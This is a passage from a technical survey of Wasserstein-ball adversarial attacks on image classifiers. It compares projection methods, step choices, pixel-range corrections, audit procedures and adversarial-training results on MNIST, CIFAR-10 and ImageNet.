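    find ψ by bisection, with μ fixed
    repeat 10 to 20 times, with ψ fixed:
        for every row i:
            Π_i = nearest row to (G_i − ψ C_i − μ)
                  with entries ≥ 0 and sum x_i
        μ_j = max(0, μ_j + step · (Σ_i Π_ij − 1))

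find ψ once more, and return the plan for that ψ and μ
```

The update raises μ_j at every overfull pixel j and lowers it elsewhere. Wu and colleagues also add momentum to these steps with Nesterov acceleration, which the listing omits. They don't give a step size, but 1/25 is safe with a 5 × 5 window, because at most 25 entries of the plan add mass to any pixel. The bisection can use the upper bound from dual projection, with G_ij replaced by G_ij − μ_j.

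To illustrate the correction, suppose a clean two-pixel image is (0.9, 0.6), the budget is 0.3, and the attack moves 0.3 from the second pixel to the first, giving (1.2, 0.3). The rows of G are then (0.9, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). A penalty of μ = 0.2 on the first pixel changes them to (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), so the corrected image is (1, 0.5), which keeps the full mass of 1.5.

The corrected plan still uses the entire budget of 0.3, although the image is now only 0.1 away from the clean one. The first pixel sends 0.1 to the second while the second sends 0.2 to the first, so two thirds of the transport cancels out. The correction searches for the nearest plan, which may include unnecessary transport, and it doesn't consider the classifier's loss.

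Convergence is slower than with bisection because the gradient steps on μ converge sublinearly. Wu and colleagues found that a few hundred alternations kept pixels within the range to about the third decimal place, which they considered enough. They recommend running the correction only at the end because it is much less efficient than solving either attack's own subproblem. The attack therefore doesn't account for the cap during its search. Correcting the plan every few rounds might let it find another way to cause a misclassification, but they don't report trying this.

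### What validity costs the attacker

On MNIST at radius 0.1, correction raised a standard classifier's accuracy under PGD with dual projection from 42.6% to 63.4%. The classifier got 98.9% of clean digits right, so the uncorrected attack appeared to fool it on about 56% of the test set and the valid attack on about 35%. More than a third of the apparent successes depended on breaking the pixel limit. Correction weakened Frank–Wolfe almost as much, raising accuracy from 48.3% to 67.5%.

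Wu and colleagues attribute the large effect on MNIST to its many white pixels, which cannot hold more mass. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.001, accuracy under dual projection rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%.

The corrected figure is an upper limit on the classifier's true accuracy within the threat model, while the uncorrected figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The upper limit may be loose, because switching to the nearest valid plan can make an attack fail where a better search would have found a valid one that succeeds. On one adversarially trained MNIST classifier, the correction gave a badly misleading result.

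The comparison with projected Sinkhorn is also uneven, but in that method's favour. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct the attack's images and let them exceed the pixel limit. A version that kept within the limit would probably look even weaker.

### Tolerances

Iterative methods satisfy the rules only approximately, and the papers differ in what they check before stopping.

| Method | Stops when |
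|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn (Wong and colleagues) | The dual function changes by at most 0.0001 plus 0.0001 times its value |
| Constrained Sinkhorn, attack (Hu and colleagues) | Plan cost exceeds ε by at most 0.01ε, and total mass is within 0.01 of 1 |
| Constrained Sinkhorn, training (Hu and colleagues) | The same two checks, with both thresholds at 0.1 |
| Dual projection and Frank–Wolfe subproblem (Wu and colleagues) | The search interval or the error in plan cost is at most 0.0001 |

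Wong and colleagues' stopping rule checks only for progress, so it doesn't directly guarantee that the image has the right total mass or stays within the limit on transport cost. Their package, *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates*, also stops after 50 iterations by default. In Wu and colleagues' MNIST tests at the original entropy weight, the method needed 80 to 92 iterations on average. A user who keeps the default may therefore get an image with the wrong total mass because the projection hasn't converged.

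Hu and colleagues' mass tolerance of 0.01 is reasonable at large radii but loose at small ones. At a radius of 0.005, the attacker may move 0.5% of the mass by one pixel, while the tolerance lets the total mass change by 1%. They use looser thresholds in training to save time. If the cost threshold of 0.1 is an absolute amount, which the paper leaves unclear, a training image at radius 0.1 could have twice the allowed transport cost.

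### An audit procedure

An evaluator can check any attack's output without knowing how the attack works. The evaluator should check the exact array that the classifier received, and check each image separately because the average can be within budget even when a few images are far over it.

1. Compare the total mass of the clean and attacked images in each colour channel. A sensible tolerance is a small fraction of the radius, such as 0.01ε times the image's mass. For a typical CIFAR-10 image at ε = 0.005, this is about 0.07 units of brightness.

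2. Record the smallest and largest pixel values and the share of mass above 1. An excess in the fifth decimal place, like the one in Wu and colleagues' corrected images, is harmless, and clipping it removes almost nothing. If the excess is larger, correct the plan instead of clipping.

3. Check the radius. If the attack saved its transport plan, confirm that the entries are nonnegative, the rows sum to the clean image, the columns sum to the attacked image, and the cost is at most δ. These checks prove that the image is in the ball, without solving anything.

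4. Compute the exact distance with a linear-program solver, using the same cost matrix as the stated threat model. For colour images, solve each channel separately and add the costs before comparing the total with δ.

5. Divide the exact distance by the budget to find the share used. In the MNIST check, this was 22% for projected Sinkhorn, 89% for corrected dual projection and 80% for corrected Frank–Wolfe.

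6. Run the classifier again on the images that passed. If an image failed a check and no correction produced a valid image that still fools the classifier, count the attack on it as unsuccessful.

The linear program is the slow part. Wu notes that standard solvers work well on small and medium problems but poorly on those with millions of variables. At p = 1 the problem can be made smaller, because mass that both images hold at the same pixel can stay there in an optimal plan. The solver then needs variables only for moves from pixels that lost mass to pixels that gained it. For a CIFAR-10 channel in which 72 pixels lost mass and 72 gained it, that means 5,184 variables instead of about a million. This shortcut doesn't work with squared distances, because several short moves can have a smaller total squared distance than one long move.

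For a large image with changes almost everywhere, the evaluator can restrict the program to the window that the attack used. The result may be larger than the true distance but never smaller, so any image that passes is valid.

The share of the budget used is more informative when computed on attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Some attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so their successful images may use little of the budget even if the attack is strong. If the images the classifier still labels correctly use only a small share, the evaluator should run a stronger attack before crediting the classifier with robustness.

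## Running the attack on classifiers without Wasserstein training

Two attacks that both produce valid images can still yield very different accuracies for the same classifier, depending on whether the evaluator keeps the radius fixed, how many rounds they allow, and how they take each gradient step. The 2020 experiments suggest that the gradient step matters about as much as the projection, at least on MNIST.

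### Fixed and growing radii

Wong and colleagues let the radius grow during the attack. On MNIST they started at 0.3 and multiplied the radius by 1.1 every 10 rounds, stopping when the classifier made a mistake or after 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10 they started at 0.001, used a factor of 1.17 and allowed 400 rounds. One run then gives the accuracy at every radius, which is the share of images the classifier still labeled correctly when the attack passed that radius.

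The drawback is that small radii get very few rounds. The MNIST attack spends 10 rounds at each radius and only 60 in total before it passes 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy at radius 0.001 comes from 10 rounds and the accuracy at 0.1 from about 300. The MNIST schedule also gives no accuracy for radii below 0.3, where stronger attacks already fool the classifier on nearly every digit.

Wu and colleagues instead ran a separate attack at each fixed radius, from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and from 0.001 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran projected Sinkhorn this way on the 2019 MNIST classifier, with the 2019 entropy weight and step size. Accuracy at radius 0.5 was 40%, compared with about 50% in the original growing-radius test. The protocol may not explain the whole difference, because the 2019 code clips pixel values, while Wu and colleagues let projected Sinkhorn exceed the pixel-value limit.

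A growing radius is convenient for a first look at a classifier or for estimating the budget each image needs. A fixed radius is better for reporting an accuracy that others will compare with their own, and the evaluator should keep adding rounds until the accuracy stops falling. Under either protocol, images the classifier gets wrong without an attack count as errors at every radius.

### The direction and length of each step

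The 2019 attack took sign steps, which change every pixel by the same amount. Hu and colleagues changed both the length and the direction of the step. They set the length to 0.06 of the image's total mass. In a digit with a total mass of 100, a pixel can therefore change by up to 6 units of brightness before the projection, compared with 0.1 units in the 2019 attack.

They replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, which is the steepest direction for a step of fixed L2 length. They scaled it so that the largest change to any pixel was the same as in the sign step. Pixels with small gradients therefore changed less than in the sign step.

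They tested each change on the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The radii are on Hu and colleagues' scale, which is ε times the number of pixels, and only the MNIST values convert reliably.

| | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius ε on MNIST | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
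| MNIST, 2019 attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
| MNIST, longer sign step | 100 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST, longer step in the L2 direction | 100 | 90 | 85 | 68 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 attack | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, longer sign step | 81 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, longer step in the L2 direction | 76 | 68 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

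At small and medium radii, most of the gain came from the new direction. On MNIST at a printed value of 100, the longer step lowered accuracy by 6 points and the new direction by another 49. At 500, most of the gain came from the longer step, which alone lowered accuracy from 83% to 12%. Hu and colleagues didn't report results for the new direction with the original step length, so we can't tell how much it would have helped alone.

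The MNIST entries of 100% need some caution, because Wong and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 96.95% for their adversarially trained MNIST classifier, and an attack can't raise a classifier's accuracy. Perhaps these rows count only digits that the classifier got right before the attack, or come from a small sample. The differences between rows should still be informative. The CIFAR-10 entries don't have this problem, since Wu and colleagues measured 81.7% accuracy on clean images for the released classifier.

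Direction likely has this effect because all pixels in a Wasserstein ball share one budget, and the attacker has to choose which moves to make. In an L∞ ball, each pixel has its own budget, so the attacker may as well use all of it on every pixel, and only the sign of the gradient matters.

For example, suppose an image contains two separate pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the budget allows 0.1 of mass to move one pixel. In the first pair the gradient is −1 at the source and 1 at the destination, so each unit of mass moved raises the loss by about 2. In the second pair the gradients are −0.01 and 0.01, so each unit raises it by about 0.02. A sign step changes both pairs by the same amount, so the projection splits the budget equally between them and the loss rises by about 0.10. If the step follows the gradient and is long enough, the whole budget goes to the first pair and the loss rises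 by 0.20. With 99 pairs like the second instead of one, the sign step would raise the loss by only about 0.004.

We can see why length matters by expanding the squared distance in the projection. Let x be the current image, d the direction and η the step length. Projecting x + ηd onto the ball is then the same as solving

maximise ⟨d, z⟩ − ‖x − z‖₂² / (2η) over all images z in the ball

As η grows, the second term shrinks, and the projection approaches the allowed image that gains the most along d. If d is the gradient, finding that image is the linear problem that the Frank–Wolfe attack solves in each round. If d holds only the gradient's signs, a longer step solves the linear problem more accurately, but the problem is less useful. The same rearrangement divides the entropy weight by η. Short steps therefore make the entropy term larger, which weakens projected Sinkhorn considerably.

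Lengthening the step helps only up to a point. On an MNIST classifier that Hu and colleagues trained, raising the step length from 0.02 to 0.08 increased the running time from 1.8 to 3.0 hours, but accuracy hardly changed above 0.04. Above 0.08, the Sinkhorn iterations ran into numerical problems. Hu and colleagues used half the radius as the step length whenever that was below 0.06, so at every radius below 0.12.

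The same changes had a large effect on a standard MNIST classifier. Hu and colleagues measured the mean radius needed to fool it over the whole test set, which was 0.443 for the 2019 attack and 0.135 for the new one. Adding only their cap on pixel values raised the mean to 0.460, and the new step then cut it by about 70%. The run took 38 minutes with either step.

### Standard classifiers on three datasets

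In 2019, Wong and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that classified 94.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under the projected Sinkhorn attack, it misclassified 25% of images at radius 0.01 and 97% at radius 0.1. On MNIST, they attacked a small network with two convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of 98.9%. The attack succeeded about half the time at radius 0.5 and 94% of the time at radius 1.

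Wu and colleagues attacked the same two classifiers in 2020. They limited the sample only for ImageNet, so the other results presumably cover the full test sets of 10,000 images. The tables give accuracy in percent. The dual projection and Frank–Wolfe rows include the correction for overfull pixels, while the projected Sinkhorn rows don't.

| MNIST (98.9% clean) | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
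|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/1,000 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 59.1 | 40.1 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/1,500 | 95.2 | 82.3 | 58.2 | failed | failed |
| Dual projection | 63.4 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 67.5 | 16.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

| CIFAR-10 (94.8% clean) and ImageNet (72.0% clean) | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/3,000 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
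| CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/10,000 | 89.9 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10, dual projection | 30.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Frank–Wolfe | 33.5 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/100,000 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet, projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/200,000 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet, dual projection | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
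| ImageNet, Frank–Wolfe | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Dual projection cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. The 2019 attack reached about the same accuracy at 0.1, a radius twenty times larger. Even at 0.001, the classifier got fewer than a third of the images right. For a CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of about 1,444, that radius allows roughly 1.4 units of brightness to move by one pixel. This is a little under half the brightness of a white pixel, which holds 3 units across its three colour channels.

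The MNIST classifier keeps 63% of its accuracy at a radius of 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. This hundredfold difference exaggerates how much more robust it is, because a digit has much less mass than a photograph. If a digit's total mass is 100, a radius of 0.1 allows 10 units of brightness to move one pixel, about seven times as much as 0.001 allows on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results are the least certain because they come from only the first 100 validation images. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, and it classified 72 of those images correctly without an attack. An accuracy of 7% on 100 images is compatible with a true value from about 3% to 14%.

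The projected Sinkhorn rows for ImageNet also can't come from a sample of 100 images, because they include accuracies such as 52.4% and 38.1%. Wu's thesis has the same figures. All ten entries match whole numbers of images out of 147, which suggests that these rows used a different sample. The gap between 38% and 7% accuracy is too wide for a difference in samples to change which attack is stronger, but the exact size of the gap isn't reliable.

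Accuracy under dual projection on ImageNet also barely falls as the radius grows, from 9% at 0.001 to 7% at 0.005. Before correction it was zero at both radii, so the attack had fooled the classifier on every image. Correcting to the nearest valid transport plan made the attack fail on only 7% to 9% of them.

### How much of the gap comes from the projection

The drop from 65.6% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 may not be due to exact projection alone, because the two attacks also took different steps. Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn with sign steps, as in 2019. For dual projection, they divided the gradient by its largest entry, which preserves the relative sizes of its entries. Hu and colleagues found this same step direction to be much better.

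The step length was also suboptimal for projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues found that a length of 1.0 lowered accuracy further on the first batch of images but caused numerical overflow on later batches, so they reported results with 0.1. The 65.6% is therefore the best result from the sign-step settings that ran reliably, and a better step might have made the attack much stronger.

We can roughly compare the two 2020 papers on MNIST. The accuracy at a given radius is the share of images for which the attack needs a larger radius to succeed, so the area under the accuracy curve is the mean radius needed. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives about 0.13 for dual projection and 0.14 for Frank–Wolfe. Hu and colleagues' mean was 0.135, with a projection that still had the entropy term. Both papers report a clean accuracy of 98.9% for the standard classifier, though the networks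 may differ.

On a standard MNIST classifier, a better step seems to have helped about as much as replacing the projection. This was not the case for the MNIST classifier trained against projected Sinkhorn, where the ablation figures imply an accuracy of about 50% at radius 0.1, while accuracy under dual projection was 1.1%.

The question is still open for standard CIFAR-10 classifiers because Hu and colleagues didn't report an attack on one. Running projected Sinkhorn with gradient-direction steps at radius 0.005, or dual projection with sign steps, would separate the effect of the projection from that of the step type. Until someone does this, the 3.4% is good evidence that the classifier is fragile, but we can't attribute the difference from 65.6% to the projection alone.

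### Binarised and Lp-robust classifiers

Wong and colleagues also tested whether defences against per-pixel noise would help. Binarisation turns every pixel fully black or fully white before classification, so small changes to a clean black or white pixel disappear. On MNIST this easily stops many L∞ attacks, with little loss of clean accuracy (98.73%). The binarised classifier did only marginally better than the standard one against projected Sinkhorn.

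This makes sense given the size of the budget. If a white pixel sends half its brightness to a black neighbour, both end up at the threshold, and moving slightly more flips them. This uses about 0.5 units of the budget. For a digit with a total mass of 100, a radius of 0.5 gives a budget of 50 units, enough to flip about 100 such pairs, which could redraw much of the digit's edge.

Training against L∞ noise helped more. Wong and colleagues used an MNIST classifier with a provable guarantee against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The attack needed a much larger radius to fool it as often as it fooled the standard classifier, although accuracy eventually fell to zero. When they let mass move only within a 3 × 3 window, accuracy stopped falling at 41%, even at a radius of 1.83, while the standard classifier fell to 2.8%. The attack worked much better with larger windows, so the 41% reflects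 the window more than the classifier. An evaluator who sees accuracy level off as the radius grows should therefore suspect the attack first.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a guarantee against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value dropped from 66% accuracy on clean images to 61% at radius 0.1. At the same radius, the standard ResNet-18 lost more than 90 points and fell to 3%. The classifier with the guarantee was a smaller network and had lower clean accuracy, but its much smaller loss seems to show that L∞ robustness carries over to attacks that move pixel mass.

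Neither of the 2020 papers retested the binarised or L∞-certified classifiers with the stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues attacked only standard and Wasserstein-trained classifiers. Hu and colleagues show one altered ImageNet image that fools a classifier trained against L2 noise, but give no accuracy. The 61% therefore still comes from an attack that needed 20 times the radius that dual projection needed to defeat a standard classifier.

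I expect a retest would lower this figure considerably. The L∞ guarantee covers attacks that spread small changes over many pixels, and projected Sinkhorn tends to produce such changes because of its entropy term. Dual projection and Frank–Wolfe can use the same budget to make large changes to a few pixels, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Training against L∞ noise may still help, but the 2019 result isn't enough to tell how much.

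### What the altered pixels look like

Wong and colleagues attributed the outlines in their perturbations to the Wasserstein ball, while Wu and colleagues attributed them to the entropy term. Wong and colleagues' 2019 perturbations were also faint, with no pixel in ten example CIFAR-10 images changing by more than 0.165 in total over its three colour channels.

The Frank–Wolfe attack provides the best evidence for Wu and colleagues' view, because they could vary its entropy weight without changing the rest of the method. On MNIST at radius 0.2, CIFAR-10 at 0.002 and ImageNet at 0.005, the outlines appeared only with the large weight. With the small weight, the changes to the images were sparse, as they were with dual projection, which has no entropy term.

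The results in Wong and colleagues' appendix fit this explanation. When they raised the power in the transport cost, the attack moved larger amounts of mass and the images looked blockier, which partly offset the blur from a heavy entropy weight.

The comparison depends on the attack's step size. To show the outlines clearly with projected Sinkhorn, Wu and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 rounds. With the usual step size of 0.1, the changes were often blurry without clearly following the shapes, though they still covered far more pixels than those from the newer attacks. The evidence is also purely visual and comes from a small number of images. Neither group measured how closely the changes match the edges.

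Part of the original observation still holds on MNIST, but for a simpler reason. The black background has no mass to move, so any attack with a 5 × 5 window has to stay close to the digit, whatever its entropy weight. In a photograph, almost every pixel has some mass, so the threat model doesn't keep the changes near an object's outline.

Judging an attack's strength by eye can be misleading. Soft changes along the edges of an object may look more natural, but they suggest that the entropy term is using much of the budget. A stronger attack is more likely to leave a few isolated specks, which may be easier to notice on a small image.

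### Newer classifiers

All of these results come from convolutional networks tested in 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how well a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, would withstand the same attacks. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 and open-CLIP in 2024, but they used one-pixel shifts instead of searching a Wasserstein ball.

The attacks need no changes for a transformer, because they use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The evaluator should apply them to brightness values between 0 and 1, before any rescaling inside the classifier, since rescaled pixels can be negative and negative mass has no meaning here.

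A new test on ImageNet should also include radii well below 0.001. The ResNet-50's accuracy had already fallen to 9% at that radius, so the published radii are too large to show where the drop begins, and a more robust classifier would be hard to compare with it. The test should use many more than 100 images and report accuracy before and after the pixel correction, so that readers can tell whether the classifier withstood the attack or the correction undid it.

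## Training a classifier against Wasserstein attacks

Valid attacks fool standard classifiers at small radii, so all three groups tried adversarial training. How well it works depends on the attack used to generate the training images. On MNIST, the classifier that Wong and colleagues trained against projected Sinkhorn did worse under the 2020 attacks than an undefended classifier.

### Three training recipes

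The table shows Wong and colleagues' projected Sinkhorn recipe, Hu and colleagues' constrained Sinkhorn recipe and Wu and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe recipe.

| | Projected Sinkhorn (2019) | Constrained Sinkhorn (2020) | Frank–Wolfe (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius on MNIST | Grows from 0.1 to 2.1 | Grows from 0.1 to 10 (scale unclear) | Fixed at 0.3 |
| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Grows from 0.01 to 0.38 | Grows from 0.1 to 10 (scale unclear) | Fixed at 0.005 |
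| Attack rounds per image | Up to 50 | Not stated | 40 on MNIST, up to 30 on CIFAR-10 |
| Clean accuracy, MNIST | 96.95% | 92.8% | 95.83% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 80.69% | 84.4% | 82.57% |

In the 2019 recipe, the attack on each training image starts at the smallest radius. Every five rounds, the trainer multiplies the radius by 1.4 on MNIST or 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The attack stops when it fools the classifier or reaches 50 rounds, and the trainer then uses the resulting image to update the classifier's weights.

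Wong and colleagues chose a growing radius to avoid what they call a "robustness cliff", where a classifier trained at one radius fails suddenly at a slightly larger one. The schedule also helps when an attack at the full radius, such as 2.1, would produce an image that no classifier could get right. The attack will usually have succeeded at a smaller radius, and the trainer uses that milder version.

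Hu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, with looser tolerances than in their attacks. They write that the radius grew exponentially from 0.1 to 10, but they don't specify whether it grew within each attack or over the course of training.

The scale of that range is also unclear. If ε itself reaches 10, all the mass in an image could move ten pixels. A 5 × 5 window limits each move to about 2.8 pixels, so the budget would stop limiting the attack well before the end of the schedule. If the range instead uses the scale of the reported results, ε times the number of pixels, then ε runs only from about 0.0001 to 0.013 on MNIST.

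Wu and colleagues kept the radius fixed and used the faster Frank–Wolfe attack. By their timings on CIFAR-10, the projections in a full 50-round projected Sinkhorn attack take roughly 40 to 85 times as much computation as the subproblems in a full 30-round Frank–Wolfe attack. The real saving is smaller, partly because the projected Sinkhorn attack often stops early.

On MNIST they also tried radii of 0.4 and 0.5, but training collapsed, and they don't explain why. Perhaps the attack fooled the untrained classifier on nearly every image and left it nothing useful to learn from. A Frank–Wolfe attack whose radius starts small and grows might avoid this, but none of the three groups reports trying one.

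### How the 2019 results held up

Wu and colleagues attacked their own classifiers and the 2019 classifiers that Wong and colleagues had released, which are labeled "Sinkhorn-trained" in the tables. The tables give accuracy in percent. The projected Sinkhorn attack uses its original entropy weight.

| MNIST | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Wasserstein training, dual projection | 63.4 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
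| Sinkhorn-trained, projected Sinkhorn | 95.0 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Sinkhorn-trained, dual projection | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Frank–Wolfe-trained, projected Sinkhorn | 94.9 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Frank–Wolfe-trained, dual projection | 92.6 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 70.7 | 59.7 |
| Frank–Wolfe-trained, Frank–Wolfe | 92.5 | 88.1 | 82.1 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
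|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Wasserstein training, dual projection | 30.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Sinkhorn-trained, projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Sinkhorn-trained, dual projection | 72.5 | 64.4 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Sinkhorn-trained, Frank–Wolfe | 72.4 | 64.0 | 55.5 | 47.8 | 41.2 |
| Frank–Wolfe-trained, projected Sinkhorn | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
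| Frank–Wolfe-trained, dual projection | 76.8 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 56.8 |
| Frank–Wolfe-trained, Frank–Wolfe | 77.4 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

The main claim for the 2019 defence was 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.1. The Frank–Wolfe attack reduced accuracy to 41.2% at radius 0.005, which is twenty times smaller. Wu and colleagues didn't test this classifier at 0.1, but the attack by Hu and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 20% at a printed radius of 100. Any conversion of that value gives less than 0.1, so the accuracy at 0.1 can't be much above 20%.

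The 2019 training still helped on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.005, the Sinkhorn-trained classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under dual projection, compared with 3.4% for the standard one. On MNIST, the training lowered accuracy under dual projection at radius 0.1 to 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the standard classifier.

Frank–Wolfe training did better on both datasets. The resulting classifiers' lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks was 59.7% on MNIST at radius 0.5 and 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005. Under dual projection, the MNIST classifier's accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points with each 0.1 increase in radius, with no sudden drop past its training radius of 0.3.

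The stronger attack may not account for the whole improvement, because the training radii also differ. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius in this test was 0.005. Frank–Wolfe training used exactly that radius, while the smallest radius in the 2019 recipe was 0.01. Training with projected Sinkhorn at a fixed radius of 0.005 would separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues don't report doing so.

Each figure is the lowest of three separate averages, one for each attack, so it could be lower if an image counted as correctly classified only when all three attacks fail on it.

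Hu and colleagues reported that their MNIST classifier kept 81% accuracy at radius 0.13, 41% at 0.51 and 14% at 1.02 under their own attack. The same attack left the 2019 MNIST classifier with 39% accuracy at 0.13, whereas dual projection left it with 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1. Hu and colleagues may therefore have overestimated their classifier's robustness. Frank–Wolfe training looks better, because its classifier had higher clean accuracy and kept 59.7% at 0.5 under an attack that is probably stronger.

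### Overfitting to a weak attack

Wu and colleagues write that the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST classifier seems to have overfitted to the attack used in training. Hu and colleagues also suspected this, because at large radii their own classifier did worse under the 2019 attack than the 2019 classifier did, and a larger network didn't close the gap. They compare the suspected overfitting with "catastrophic overfitting", in which a classifier trained against a single sign step withstands that step but loses most of its accuracy under PGD.

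Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss anywhere in the Wasserstein ball, but it can only lower the loss on the images that the attack finds. The classifier can lower that loss by classifying the whole ball correctly, or by leaving the errors in place and changing the gradients so that the attack no longer reaches them. If the attack is weak, the second may be easier to learn, and the training loss will be just as low.

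Projected Sinkhorn produces images that stay close to the clean image, with small changes spread over many pixels. Training on these images would rarely expose a classifier to a large amount of mass moved to a single pixel, which often happens under dual projection. This explanation fits the results, but the paper doesn't test it directly.

The 2019 recipe also trained with sign steps, which probably explains part of the MNIST classifier's weakness to steps that follow the gradient itself.

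The classifier trained against Frank–Wolfe may have learned something specific to that attack. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005, its accuracy was 62.6% under Frank–Wolfe and 56.8% under dual projection, a gap of nearly 6 points. On the standard and Sinkhorn-trained classifiers, the same two attacks came within about 1 point of each other. The larger gap is a good reason to test a defence with at least one attack that wasn't used in its training.

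### Signs that the attack is failing

A robust classifier and a failing attack both produce high accuracy, but we can often tell them apart by plotting accuracy against the radius. Every image within radius 0.1 of the original is also within radius 0.5, so accuracy under a perfect attack cannot rise as the radius grows. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

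In tests by Wu and colleagues, Frank–Wolfe with the pixel-range correction became less effective against the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST classifier as the radius grew. The classifier's accuracy was 4.8% at radius 0.1, then rose to 21.6%, 34.5%, 39.2% and, at 0.5, 39.6%. Someone who saw only the result at 0.5 would conclude that the classifier had some robustness. Without the correction, accuracy fell steadily from 0.8% to zero.

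Wu and colleagues say that the correction doesn't seem "compatible" with Frank–Wolfe on this classifier, and that a better solution without the pixel limit doesn't necessarily lead to a better one with it. This is probably because a larger budget lets the attack move more mass onto pixels that are already white, so the correction, which doesn't account for the loss, has to undo more of the plan.

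The evaluator can partly correct the results without running a new attack. Any valid image that fools the classifier at radius 0.1 also counts at 0.5, so the accuracy at 0.5 is at most 4.8%. Carrying successful images forward to larger radii keeps the reported accuracy curve from rising. The original curve is still worth reporting, because readers can see from it that the attack had trouble.

The same classifier's accuracy also rose with the attack radius in a second test, which used no correction. Under projected Sinkhorn with an entropy weight of 1/1,500, accuracy was 82.7% at radius 0.3, 85.2% at 0.4 and 90.5% at 0.5. The cause may be numerical, since the same weight failed outright at 0.4 and 0.5 on the standard classifier.

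Accuracy that stays flat as the attack radius grows is also suspicious. Hu and colleagues attacked their own CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 52% accuracy at a printed radius of 100, then 43% at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Varying the step length from 0.02 to 0.08 moved this plateau by only about a point. They conclude from this that longer steps don't break the classifier, but they don't comment on the plateau.

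Two other results in the paper make me doubt that the plateau is real robustness. The same attack reduced the 2019 CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 1% at a printed radius of 500, so images that far away can be very damaging. And a plain Gaussian blur five pixels wide, which uses no information about the classifier, reduced the accuracy of the paper's own classifier to 35.1%.

That blur had an average transport distance of 1.6 and fits inside a 5 × 5 window. If the printed radii were scaled up by 1,024, the number of pixel positions, 1,600 corresponds to a radius of 1.56. The attack could then have produced many of the blurred images, so it should have done at least about as well as the blur. If the multiplier is 3,072, the radius is only 0.52 and we can't conclude anything from this comparison.

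The uncorrected attack searches a larger set of images than the corrected one, so it should never leave higher accuracy. But on the Frank–Wolfe-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 0.005, Frank–Wolfe left 63.9% accuracy without correction and 62.6% with it. The difference is small, but it suggests that the uncorrected search missed stronger adversarial images. Dual projection gave the expected order, leaving 56.2% accuracy without correction and 56.8% with it.

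Finally, an attack may barely lower accuracy. Projected Sinkhorn lowered the accuracy of the Sinkhorn-trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 81.7% to 81.5% as the radius grew from 0.001 to 0.005. In such cases, it makes sense to increase the radius until accuracy approaches random guessing. If it never does, the evaluator should try a different attack or test the classifier on images that fool another classifier.

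### Has anyone else tested these classifiers?

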